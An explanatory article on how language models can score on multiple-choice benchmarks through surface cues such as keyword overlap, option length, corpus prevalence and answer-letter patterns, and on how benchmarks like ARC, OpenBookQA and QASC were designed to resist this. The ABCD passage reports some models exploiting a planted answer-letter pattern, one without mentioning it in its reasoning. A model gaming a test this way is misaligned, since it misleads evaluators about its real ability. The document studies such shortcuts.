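# Keyword matching in multiple-choice tests of language models, and question design meant to prevent it

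## What is a keyword-matching shortcut?

Developers test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and readers usually take a high score as evidence that a model knows a subject or can reason about it. That inference fails if the model can find the right option from the wording alone. The simplest way is keyword matching, in which the model chooses the option whose words overlap with the question's words, or commonly occur near them in text, whether or not it understands either. Test writers in schools and medical colleges struggled with the same problem long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

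A multiple-choice item has a question, called the stem, and a set of options. The correct option is the key, and the others are distractors. A good distractor tempts somebody who does not know the material. The chance score is the average accuracy of random guessing. It equals one divided by the number of options, so it is 25% with four options and 33% with three. Luck averages out over a long test. On 100 four-option items, a guesser gets 25 right on average and reaches 35 on only about 2% of attempts. The testing specialist Thomas Haladyna similarly argues that random guessing is an overrated threat to test scores (Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*).

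A surface cue is a feature of an item's wording or form that can lead a model to the correct answer without the knowledge the item tests. Cues distort scores more than luck does because they push every score in the same direction. If a model uses a cue to answer a share *c* of the items correctly and guesses on the rest, its expected score is *c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*, where *k* is the number of options per item. If a fifth of the items in a four-option test carry the cue, the expected score is 40%, however long the test is.

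Benchmarks use multiple-choice questions mainly because they are cheap. *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice*, a paper on tests of factual knowledge, lists low development costs and automatic scoring among the format's chief advantages. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs*, trace the format back to a Kansas reading test of 1914 and the US Army's intelligence tests of 1917, after which machine grading replaced marking by hand. Model developers use it for much the same reason, since a program only has to compare the model's choice with the key and nobody has to judge free prose. Balepur and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking of models. But good questions take time to write, about an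 hour each by one estimate from nursing education, and hurried writers leave cues to the answer.

### An invented item

Here is an invented item about osmosis, the movement of water through a membrane toward the side with more dissolved material. A hypertonic solution holds more dissolved material than the inside of the cell, so water leaves the cell. The stem is "What does osmosis do when a cell sits in a hypertonic solution?", and the options are these:

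| Option | Content words shared with the stem | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Osmosis moves water out of the cell into the hypertonic solution (key) | osmosis, cell, hypertonic, solution | 4 |
| The cell divides | cell | 1 |
| Chlorophyll turns red | none | 0 |
| Nothing is produced | none | 0 |

Content words are the words left in a sentence after removing grammatical words such as "what", "the" and "into". The stem has five (osmosis, cell, sits, hypertonic, solution), and the key repeats four of them. A program that picks the option sharing the most content words with the stem will answer correctly without using any biology. It makes the same choice when nonsense words replace the technical ones. Given "What does flurbing do when a wock sits in a glanty dorp?", it chooses "Flurbing moves tibs out of the wock into the glanty dorp" over "The wock divides".

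The item has another weakness, unrelated to shared words. The key has eleven words and each distractor has three. Only the key describes a process in any detail, while "Chlorophyll turns red" is plainly odd and "Nothing is produced" looks like filler. Someone who had never seen the stem would probably still pick the key.

### Cues that need the stem, and cues in the options alone

The shared words and the uneven lengths are different kinds of cue. A model needs the stem to use shared words, because the cue is a match between the stem and an option. The same is true of words that often occur together. "Water" does not appear in the osmosis stem, but it appears near "osmosis" in so much writing that a model trained on that writing will link the two. Length, detail and oddity are properties of the options, so a model can use them without seeing the stem.

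Some cues work only when the reader can see the stem. The *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021), the manual of the US National Board of Medical Examiners, describes a patient who "speaks of experiencing the world as unreal" and asks for the name of the symptom. The options are depersonalization, derailment, derealization, focal memory deficit and signal anxiety. "Unreal" in the stem gives away "derealization", the only option that contains "real". With the stem hidden, a reader might notice that three of the five options begin with "de" but would have no reason to pick the right one. The repetition can also be in meaning alone, as when a stem mentions bone pain and the correct answer begins with "osteo-", from the Greek for bone. A program that counts identical words would miss both repetitions, but a language model that has learned which words go together might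 well catch them.

A word repeated from the question is a cue only when some options contain it and others don't, so Billings and colleagues suggest either replacing the repeated word or using it in every option. Matching leads to the right answer only when the repeated word is in the correct option. Haladyna gives an item in which Mediterranean avocados grow in the "Mediterranean coastal region", where matching succeeds. He points out that a repeated word in a wrong option turns the item into a trick, as in a question that asks which country Panama hats come from and offers Panama as a wrong option. Whether matching works on a whole benchmark therefore depends on how often the repeated word is in the correct option.

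For a cue in the options alone, the guide has an item on where local anesthetics work best. Each of its five options combines an electrical form of the drug with a side of the nerve membrane:

- anionic, inside
- cationic, inside (key)
- cationic, outside
- uncharged, inside
- uncharged, outside

"Anionic" occurs in only one of the five options, so a shrewd reader drops it. "Inside" occurs three times and "outside" twice, so "inside" looks better. That leaves "cationic, inside" and "uncharged, inside". Three of the five options involve a charge, so the reader picks "cationic, inside", which is correct. Educators call this convergence. It arises when a writer starts from the correct answer and makes the wrong ones by varying its parts, so the correct answer has the most in common with the other options.

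An options-only test measures a model's accuracy when it sees the options without the stem. A score well above chance means that the options themselves carry information about the key. The test can expose convergence, telltale length and the odd one out, but it cannot detect keyword matching, because it removes the words that the model would match. A model could score at chance (25% with four options) on an options-only test even if every key in the benchmark repeats words from the stem. The test would probably flag the osmosis item, but only because of its eleven-word key, and an editor who then evened out the lengths might leave all four shared words in place.

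Researchers do not always define "shortcut" the same way. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding faults in benchmark items, uses the word only for cues in the options and classes a correct answer that repeats wording from the question as a writing error. Below, the term covers both.

### Testwiseness and the item-writing rules

Educators call the skill of exploiting such cues testwiseness. According to *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness*, a study of English listening tests, Thorndike introduced the concept in 1951, and Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined it in 1965 as a person's ability to use a test's features and format, or the testing situation, to get a high score.

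Skill at using cues in test questions can be measured, and it seems to grow with schooling. Crehan, Slakter and Koehler (1974), in *Longitudinal Studies of Test-Wiseness*, tested 539 students in grades 5 to 11 twice, two years apart, on four kinds of cue, including resemblance between stem and option. Scores rose significantly in four of five comparisons. In *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985), 39 entering medical students took two 24-item tests built around six cues, including the length of the correct option and a link between stem and option. They averaged about 64% and 66%, when guessing would have given at most 50%. The group was small and the items were designed to contain cues, so the result shows that students can use cues but is little evidence of how often real exams contain them. Carter (1986), in *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, found seventh-graders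 quite proficient at working out answers from secondary clues. Their teachers' comments suggested that the teachers did not know they were supplying these clues.

The repeated word is called a clang cue or clang association. Haladyna and Downing warned against it in their 1989 list of rules, which the Schreyer Institute's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules* reproduces. Most later work cites the list in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002). The review checked 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks on testing and 27 studies and reviews. One guideline tells writers to avoid giving clues to the right answer. An online summary of the list, *Haladyna (2002)*, names six kinds of clue, including clang associations, conspicuous correct choices and absurd options. Much of the support for these rules is agreement among textbook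 authors, which is weaker evidence than an experiment on each rule would be.

Tarrant, Knierim and colleagues (2006), in *The frequency of item writing flaws in multiple-choice questions*, boiled the literature down to 19 rules and applied them to 2,770 questions from five years of nursing exams in one Hong Kong department. Four reviewers judged every question and settled their disagreements in panel meetings. They found at least one flaw in 46.2% of the questions. Most of the 19 rules deal with clarity or format, such as negative stems and vague terms, and relatively few concern cues. The main ones are these, sorted by where the cue lies:

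| Flaw | What gives the key away | Where the cue lies | Questions with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word repeats | The key repeats words of the stem | Stem and options | 112 (4.0%) |
| Logical cue | The stem asks for a drug, say, and only one or two options are drugs | Stem and options | 128 (4.6%) |
| Grammatical cue | Some options do not fit the stem's sentence | Stem and options | 8 (0.3%) |
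| Longest option is correct | The key has more words or detail | Options alone | 135 (4.8%) |
| Absolute terms | Distractors contain "always" or "never" | Options alone | 47 (1.7%) |
| Convergence cue | The key combines the most frequent elements | Options alone | 6 (0.2%) |
| Implausible distractors | Nobody would choose them | Either | 184 (6.6%) |

By the formula given earlier, a 4% rate of word repeats would raise the expected score on four-option items only from 25% to about 28%, even for a student who caught every repeat, never matched wrongly and guessed on everything else. Nursing lecturers wrote or chose these questions for a classroom, though, and the rate could be quite different in a benchmark assembled by crowdworkers or software.

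Tarrant and colleagues argue that flaws of this kind favour test-wise students and may undermine validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability the test claims to measure. They did not examine students' answers, so they did not measure the effect on scores. Researchers now use language models to apply the 19 rules to AI benchmarks, but that effect remains unexamined. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, Moore and Diana (2026) reviewed fourteen reports on automated checking. They note that definitions of the rules differ between tools, and that removing a flaw from an item does not by itself show how the change affects scores.

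### Contamination and partial knowledge

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, can also raise a score in a way that resembles a shortcut. A contaminated model can answer the osmosis item from memory, even if an editor has removed every cue, whereas a shortcut also works on new items. New questions therefore help against contamination, but they need to be better written to help against shortcuts. In BenchMarker, Balepur and colleagues look for contamination by searching the web for an item's stem together with its key. They do not count pages that merely contain the relevant facts, since a test should reward learning biology from a biology page. Their search gives only indirect evidence, because an item's appearance online does not prove that a particular model trained on it.

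Partial knowledge is harder to separate from a shortcut. A student who is unsure about osmosis but knows that it does not change the colour of chlorophyll can discard that option and guess among the other three, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. That gain comes from knowing some biology. Some scoring schemes reward this explicitly. In elimination scoring, which Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber describe, test-takers strike out wrong options until they are unsure. Ruling out an option becomes a shortcut when it takes no knowledge of the subject, as when a distractor is so silly that anyone would reject it. "All of the above" is an intermediate case. Tarrant and colleagues object to it because a student who recognises two correct options can infer the rest, and so gets full credit for part of the knowledge.

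A correct answer in an options-only test can come from real knowledge. Balepur and colleagues discuss an item whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow cue. It might instead notice that the other three do not degrade and infer that the missing question is about recycling. They consider this second route much less of a problem, because the model has in effect reconstructed the question and answered it.

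Word association is the hardest kind of keyword matching to classify as a shortcut. A model that links "osmosis" with "water" has learned something true about osmosis, and that link alone would favour the correct answer on the invented item. But it would not help the model decide whether the water moves into or out of the cell.

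## How well can a program score by matching words alone?

Before large language models, programs answered school science tests mostly by using associations between words, such as "osmosis" and "water", and some did well. *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017) describes SciQ, a set of 13,679 four-option questions that crowdworkers wrote from science textbooks. On the test set, a plain search engine scored 80.0%. Two neural networks built for reading comprehension scored about 74%, even though they read passages from the same text collection as the search engine. People who could look things up on the web scored 87.8%.

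SciQ probably overstates how well a search engine can do. Each question was written from a textbook paragraph, so a sentence very close to the stem plus the key often exists. Real exams were harder. Welbl and colleagues note that the best programs reached only about 60% in a public competition on eighth-grade science questions, though search-based programs were again far ahead of neural ones. Matching was also hard to improve on. Pîrtoacă, Rebedea and Rușeți (2018), in *Improving Retrieval-Based Question Answering with Deep Inference Models*, combined search with several neural networks and beat the best search-only program by just over three points.

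Reading-comprehension tests, in which a program answers questions about a given passage, had a similar weakness. In their review of earlier work in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) say that a program could solve many of these questions by matching words with the passage or recognising a fairly simple paraphrase.

### Two matching programs

Two of the simplest programs came out of Aristo, a project at the Allen Institute for AI that aimed to pass school science exams. The retrieval solver looks for a sentence that states the answer, and the co-occurrence solver measures how strongly the words of the stem are associated with the words of an option. *Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge* (2016) used both as baselines on New York fourth-grade questions. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey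 and colleagues, 2018) ran them on a corpus of 280 gigabytes of web text, about 50 billion words.

The retrieval solver works like this:

1. Join the stem to one of the options and send the result to a search engine as a query.
2. Find the best-matching sentence in the corpus that shares at least one content word with the stem and at least one with the option.
3. Give the option that sentence's search score.
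4. Repeat for the other options and choose the one with the highest score.

For example, the question "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" has the options speed, pressure, humidity and temperature. The solver gets it right because the corpus contains the sentence "Air pressure is measured with a barometer", which matches the query for "pressure" almost word for word. The solver has in effect looked up a fact, but it cannot tell a sentence that states the fact from one that merely uses the same words.

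The co-occurrence solver never looks for a sentence that answers the question. It relies on pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two phrases occur together with how often they would do so by coincidence:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / ( *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) ) ]

Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of finding both phrases within a window of ten words, and *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*) is what it would be if they were unrelated. A PMI of zero means no association. The solver breaks the stem and each option into single words, runs of two or three words, and pairs of words with a gap between them. It computes the PMI of every stem phrase with every phrase in the option and picks the option with the highest average.

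A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a corpus has a million ten-word windows, that "air" occurs in 10,000 of them and "barometer" in 100, and that these are the only stem phrases that count. "Pressure" occurs in 5,000 windows. If it had nothing to do with "air", the two would share about 10,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 50 windows. They actually share 400, eight times as many, so with logarithms to base 2 the PMI is 3. The other pairs work the same way:

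| Option | Windows with the option | Shared with "air": expected, actual | PMI | Shared with "barometer": expected, actual | PMI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (key) | 5,000 | 50, 400 | 3 | 0.5, 32 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Humidity | 2,500 | 25, 400 | 4 | 0.25, 1 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Temperature | 10,000 | 100, 800 | 3 | 1, 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Speed | 10,000 | 100, 200 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

"Temperature" shares the most windows with the stem words, 804 against 432 for "pressure", so a program that only counted shared windows would choose it. PMI lowers its score because the word is common. Most of the winning margin for "pressure" comes from the rare, specific word "barometer".

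The averages don't capture what the question asks. Asking which property a barometer does *not* measure would barely change them, so the solver would choose the same answer. The solver also fails when a distractor is more closely associated with the question's words than the correct answer is. Clark and colleagues give the example "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?", with the options luster, mass, weight and hardness. The answer is luster, but "mineral" is more closely associated with "hardness". The retrieval solver fails as well, because people rarely write sentences like "luster can be determined by looking at something".

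### The AI2 Reasoning Challenge

Clark and colleagues worried that programs like these were distorting research. Simple methods can solve large parts of tests written for children, so average scores can rise without progress on the harder questions. The researchers therefore used the two solvers as a filter. They collected 7,787 science questions for grades 3 to 9, nearly all with four options, from state exams and other sources. About two thirds came from a partner they do not name. The 2,590 questions that both solvers got wrong became the Challenge set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy set. Together, the two sets form the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC (AI2 is the institute's nickname).

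They then tested the two solvers and several other programs on the test portions, which had 1,172 Challenge and 2,376 Easy questions. A program that gave several options as tied got partial credit if the correct answer was among them.

| Program | How it chooses | Challenge | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval solver | Best-matching sentence | 1.0% | 74.5% |
| Co-occurrence solver | Highest average PMI | 2.0% | 77.8% |
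| Retrieval solver, different corpus | Best match among 14 million science sentences | 20.3% | 62.6% |
| DecompAttn | Neural network judges whether a retrieved sentence implies the option | 24.3% | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| BiDAF | Neural network picks a phrase from retrieved text, then the option that overlaps it most | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| TableILP | Links stem and option through tables of science facts | 27.0% | 36.2% |
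| DGEM | Like DecompAttn, but also uses sentence structure | 27.1% | 59.0% |

The 1% and 2% scores follow from the selection rule. A question entered the Challenge set only if both solvers had missed it, so they could earn points there only through partial credit for ties. Two programs that guessed at random would produce the same kind of gap. On four-option questions, both would miss 56% of the time (¾ × ¾), and those questions would form a "Challenge" set on which each program scored zero. Each would score 57% on the remaining questions, even though the questions in the two sets would be equally difficult.

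The rule inflates the Easy scores too. On the two test portions combined, the retrieval solver scores about 50% and the co-occurrence solver about 53%, which is a fairer measure of how well word matching did on school science. By the formula in the first section, a program would score that much if it had a reliable cue on a little over a third of the questions and guessed on the rest.

The programs that had no part in the sorting are better evidence. Most of them scored between 50% and 63% on the Easy set, and none was significantly above chance on the Challenge set, so the filter did separate questions that matching helps answer from those it doesn't. But these programs were not independent of the filter either, because nearly all of them start by searching for sentences that resemble the stem and the option. Clark and colleagues attribute part of their failure on the Challenge set to this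 shared first step. TableILP, which does not search sentences, shows a much smaller gap between the two sets, but its tables cover little of the material and it did poorly on both.

In the table, the retrieval solver with a different corpus scored 20.3%, clearly below chance. Clark and colleagues suggest that some of the distractors that looked best in the first corpus also looked best in the second. The filter therefore left a cue against choosing the best match. Leaving ties aside, a program could run the original retrieval solver on a Challenge question, strike out its choice, guess among the other three and expect to score 33%. Where the two solvers had chosen different distractors, it could strike out both and expect 50%. In September 2018 the best score on the Challenge set was 33.87%, from a small neural network that compared the stem with each option. This is about what striking out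 one option would give, though that may well be a coincidence.

### What the Challenge questions ask for

A question could be in the Challenge set because it needs reasoning, or because the corpus happened to phrase the fact differently or match a distractor better. To see what the set contained, Clark and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 of its questions by the knowledge and reasoning they seemed to require. They list eight kinds of knowledge, from definitions to experimental method, and nine kinds of reasoning, including analogy, comparison and chains of several steps.

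Some of the example questions clearly need more than a lookup, such as one asking which offspring a cross between two pea plants could have. Others look like plain recall, such as "What is a worldwide increase in temperature called?" (answer: "global warming"). Another asks which element makes up most of the air we breathe. The answer is nitrogen, and the solvers presumably got it wrong because "oxygen" so often appears near "breathe". One of the nine kinds of reasoning is "linguistic matching", illustrated by the question "Which of the following best describes a mineral?" So even by its builders' own classification, the set was not purely a test of reasoning.

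Clark and colleagues call the sizes of their categories approximate because deciding what makes a question hard is subjective. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) objected that the categories had no clear definitions and that nobody had measured the quality of the labels. They wrote definitions and had ten annotators relabel Challenge questions. They also found that the corpus released with ARC often contains enough text to answer a question even when a simple search returns irrelevant sentences.

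Clark and colleagues estimated that their corpus mentions relevant knowledge for about 95% of the Challenge questions. For example, one question asks what prompts an animal's fight-or-flight response, and the correct answer is "competition for food". The corpus has hardly any sentences that link the two directly, but it has several that describe competition as a threat and others in which threats trigger the response. A program has to find both kinds of sentence and connect them. Neither solver can do this, though it may still be fairly modest reasoning.

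### OpenBookQA and QASC

ARC filtered existing exam questions, but for two later sets from the same institute, people wrote new questions that the solvers were meant to get wrong. For OpenBookQA, Mihaylov and colleagues showed a crowdworker a science fact, such as that metals conduct electricity, and asked for a question that combined it with everyday knowledge, such as that a suit of armor is made of metal. The worker then ran the draft through the retrieval solver and a word-association program and had to rewrite it until both failed. Five other workers answered each question, and it was kept only if at least four of them got it right.

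The retrieval solver scores 0% on the resulting 5,957 questions, again by construction. The co-occurrence solver, which was not part of this filter, scored 21.2% on the test questions, slightly below chance. People scored about 92%, so the programs did not fail because the questions were obscure or badly written. However, the filter covered only cues that involve the stem, and a network that never saw the stem scored 49.6%.

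*QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2019) targets word overlap even more directly. Workers wrote each question by combining two facts and leaving out the concept that joins them. For instance, "differential heating of air produces wind" and "wind is used for producing electricity" became "Differential heating of air can be harnessed for what?", which never mentions wind. In 96% of the questions, at least one of the two facts shares fewer than three content words with the stem and key together. The retrieval solver scored only 32% on the four-option version, but part of that low score again comes from selection, because workers had to write questions that fooled either that solver or BERT, an early language model from Google.

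Khot and colleagues then improved the program by having it search twice. It searches first with the stem and an option, then uses new words from the sentence it finds to search again. For "What can trigger immune response?", the first search would find a sentence saying that antigens do, and a second search with "antigens" could find that transplanted organs carry them, which gives the correct answer. The program's top ten sentences included both of the needed facts for 44.4% of the questions, against 2.9% with a single search. A version of BERT trained on these questions scored 78.2% with the sentences from a single search and 86.4% with those from the double search. Matching in two steps therefore got around much of the problem that missing words caused for a single search. In response, Khot and colleagues added wrong options chosen to fool BERT.

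### Scores on the Challenge set today

Language models soon overtook the matching programs. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reports that Aristo scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's eighth-grade exam, where the best system of 2016 scored 59.3%. Aristo still contained the retrieval and co-occurrence solvers, but the parts built on language models accounted for most of its performance, including on the Challenge set.

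Current models can answer most of the Challenge questions. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares 31 leading models on three question sets. ARC is one of the easier sets, and the models' scores on it are close together. On 238 questions from the Challenge set alone, the open model Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 94.5% in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026). Smaller models vary widely. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) lists five that, reasoning step by step, scored between 25%, which is chance, and 87%.

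A high score does not show how a model finds the answers. The questions have been public since 2018, so contamination may account for some of the score. Language models also learn much richer associations between words than a ten-word window can record, and a filter made from two crude solvers cannot rule out their use. Some of the score may not depend on the stem. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found that GPT-5 chose the correct answer for 55.7% of a sample of ARC questions when it saw only the options.

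## Can language models pick the right option without reading the question?

An options-only test is easy to run because the tester only has to delete the question stems. Earlier researchers ran it on programs they had first trained on items without stems. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) were the first to show that a language model can do well on the test after seeing only a few solved examples.

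Researchers gave four open models (Llama 2, Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2) only the answer options from three benchmarks: ARC's Challenge questions; MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, from history to logic; and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage. They compared the models with a majority baseline, a program that always gives the benchmark's most frequent answer letter and so scores close to 25%. The models beat it significantly in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The highest score was 58.5%, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag. Only in HellaSwag did people write the correct answers and a program write the wrong ones, so a difference in style may well have given the correct answers away.

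A year later Balepur and colleagues ran the test on twelve stronger models, without solved examples. They used 1,000 random items from each of three benchmarks: ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in 285 fields. Each model answered once directly and once after reasoning step by step. All twelve scored well above chance. These are the options-only scores of six of them, where chance is about 25%:

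| Model | ARC, direct | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

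By the formula in the first section, GPT-5's 55.7% on ARC is the score a model would get if it could identify the right answer from the options alone on about 41% of the items and guessed on the rest.

Reasoning raised accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the complete item, but in only 15 when the stem was removed. When the researchers made GPT-5 Mini reason for longer, its options-only score rose only slightly. They suggest that models solve options-only items in much the same way whether or not they reason at length.

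The prompt told models to use "any strategy necessary". With a more standard prompt, GPT-5 Mini's score on ARC fell from 52.9% to 49.4%, mainly because it declined to answer more often. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option also lowered most models' scores by a few points. None of these changes brought a score near chance. The choice of model seems to matter more than the wording of the prompt. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that on 400 Ukrainian legal questions, switching between five prompts changed a model's score by at most 6 points, while Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.6 scored 18 points apart.

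### Memory, single options and comparisons

In their 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues tried to find out where the extra accuracy came from. One possibility was that the models had memorized the answers, since all three benchmarks are public. To check this, they kept each question but either replaced all four options with copies of the correct answer, left the options blank, or removed them. A model could then reliably give the right letter only if it remembered it. The models beat the majority baseline in only one case, and by a small margin.

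That result rules out only one kind of memorisation. A model that had memorised the wording of the right answer but not its letter would fail all three versions and could still do well on the real options. The researchers acknowledge that they looked only for exact memorisation.

Another possibility is that some options look right on their own. A model might have learned that statements with "always" are usually wrong, for example. The researchers showed the models one option at a time, without the stem, and asked whether it was true. To compare the results with ordinary scores, they treated each model as if it guessed among the options it had called true:

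- If it called no option true, it scored 0.25, the same as a blind guess.
- If it called some options true but not the key, it scored 0.
- If the key was among the *n* options it called true, it scored 1/*n*.

A model that accepted the key and one distractor scored 0.5. On ARC and MMLU, models did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all the options together. They therefore benefited from comparing the options, as the shrewd reader does with the anesthetic item in the first section. On HellaSwag, however, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better when they judged each ending separately, which fits the idea that endings written by a program look odd even on their own.

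### How common the options are in text

One cue that doesn't depend on the question is how much people write about each option. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, a model that has seen far more text about Paris might favour it whatever the question is. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, measured how well a test-taker would do by favouring the options people write about most.

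For each item, the researchers joined the options into one search query, leaving out the stem, and retrieved the five passages closest to it in meaning from a text collection. They then assigned each passage to the option it resembled most. An option's prevalence is its share of the five passages, so a correct answer assigned three of them has a prevalence of 60%. The researchers applied this method to biopsychology and immunopharmacology exams from their own university and to the test questions of SciQ, the science question set written by crowdworkers. They searched English Wikipedia, a collection of textbooks, and BEIR, a broad mixture of news, forum posts and other web text.

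Keys were more prevalent than distractors in Wikipedia and in the textbooks, and the difference was significant for every question set except the three-option biopsychology items. In BEIR there was no consistent difference, although it is the largest of the three collections. A program that always chose the option most prevalent in Wikipedia would get these scores:

| Question set | Chance | Original distractors | Distractors by Qwen3-80B | Distractors by GPT-OSS-120B |
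|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology, three options | 33.3% | 34.2% | 42.0% | 33.2% |
| Biopsychology, four options | 25.0% | 30.9% | 38.5% | 25.9% |
| Immunopharmacology | 25.0% | 27.4% | 24.5% | 26.2% |
| SciQ | 25.0% | 34.0% | 39.0% | 19.4% |

With the original distractors, the gain is between 0.9 and 9 points, so the cue is real but small. On SciQ, where the gain is largest, accuracy is 34%, while the search engine in the previous section scored 80% because it could also use the stem. When a language model rewrites the distractors, the cue can grow, disappear or reverse, depending on the model (last two columns).

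Prevalence also seems to have little influence on people's answers. Zotos and colleagues asked 106 English speakers which option in each item most people would recognise. Their choices were unrelated to prevalence in most of the question sets and negatively related to it in some. The prevalence of a key did not predict how many students had answered the exam item correctly, except for a very weak link when the search also included the stem. The researchers did not test whether language models rely on prevalence, so the table shows only how much the cue could help them.

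### Patterns in the format

A model can also score above chance without using the meaning of the options. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built a benchmark called NonsenseQA to show this. Each of its 1,000 items has a stem of five to twenty random words and four options of one to six random words. They chose each correct option at random, so nobody can work out the answer, and a legitimate score should be about 25%.

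In one experiment, 13 open models received five solved examples before each question, as is common in benchmarking. In one run, the correct answer was option A in the question and all five examples, in the next it was B, and so on. A model could therefore get every question right by repeating the letter from the examples, and some did this. Averaged over the four positions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 95.4% and Nemotron-Cascade-8B 95.2%, and none of the 13 models averaged below 40%.

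GPT-OSS-20B used the pattern openly, referring to the examples' answers in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B never mentioned them but still averaged 67%. Gemma-3-27B picked up the pattern only some of the time. According to a summary of *ABCD* for general readers, models could exploit the letter of the earlier answers, their position in the list, and the built-in order of A to D.

To remove these patterns, Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with identical dashes and told the model to write out its chosen option in full. A small program then matched the model's answer to the closest option.

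| Model | Letters | Dashes and full text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.4% | 54.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.2% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 89.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 26.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 40.3% | 30.4% |

The scores of seven of the 13 models fell to between 27% and 31%. Requiring models to write out the answer lowered scores more than the dashes did. Neither change removes position as a cue, which may be why a few models stayed well above chance.

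The 95% scores depend on deliberately putting the key in the same place in every example. Ordinary benchmarks do not do this, and the pattern does not help when the examples' keys are spread evenly. Even when the researchers lined up the keys in the same way on real questions, the effect was smaller. On ARC, Gemma-3-27B scored 96.6% in both formats and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92.5% to 88.8%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, GPT-OSS-20B lost ten points. Format patterns probably explain little of the options-only scores above, because the 2025 study gave no solved examples.

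### Guessing the missing question

Some researchers take a high score from the options alone as a sign that a benchmark is faulty. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found that models scored 34% on SuperGPQA without seeing the questions, where chance is 10%. They call the cues that make this possible shortcuts. A language model helped write SuperGPQA, and they suspect that the growing use of model-written options is making the problem worse.

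The other explanation is that the model infers the question from the options and then answers it, as with the soda can in the first section, which takes knowledge of the subject. Rudinger, Balepur and their co-authors have gathered most of the evidence for this explanation, beginning with the 2024 study. In that study, models wrote a question that fitted the options and then answered it. This worked about as well as answering directly on ARC and MMLU, and better on HellaSwag for three of the four models. Using a random question from the benchmark instead gave lower scores in 11 of 12 cases, so the invented questions contained useful information.

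The researchers then read a sample of the questions that Llama 2 had invented for ARC items. In 43 cases, the invented question made sense and Llama 2 had chosen the correct answer, and 42% of these questions matched the original in meaning. None matched when Llama 2 had chosen a wrong answer. They concluded that Llama 2 does sometimes infer the question, but that this cannot explain its whole score.

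Stronger models write out their reasoning, which researchers can then study. For the 2025 paper, one researcher read 180 reasoning traces from ARC items shown without their questions, 60 each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B, and sorted them by strategy. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the traces and agreed with the first 93% of the time.

| Strategy | What the model does | Example |
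|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Picks an option that is true in itself | Living things need energy to survive |
| Elimination | Discards options that are false in themselves | Spiders do not eat grass |
| Naming patterns | Points out what the options have in common | Three of them are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | Guesses the stem and answers it | The question is probably about getting reliable results |
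| Shallow cues | Uses a feature unrelated to the subject | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

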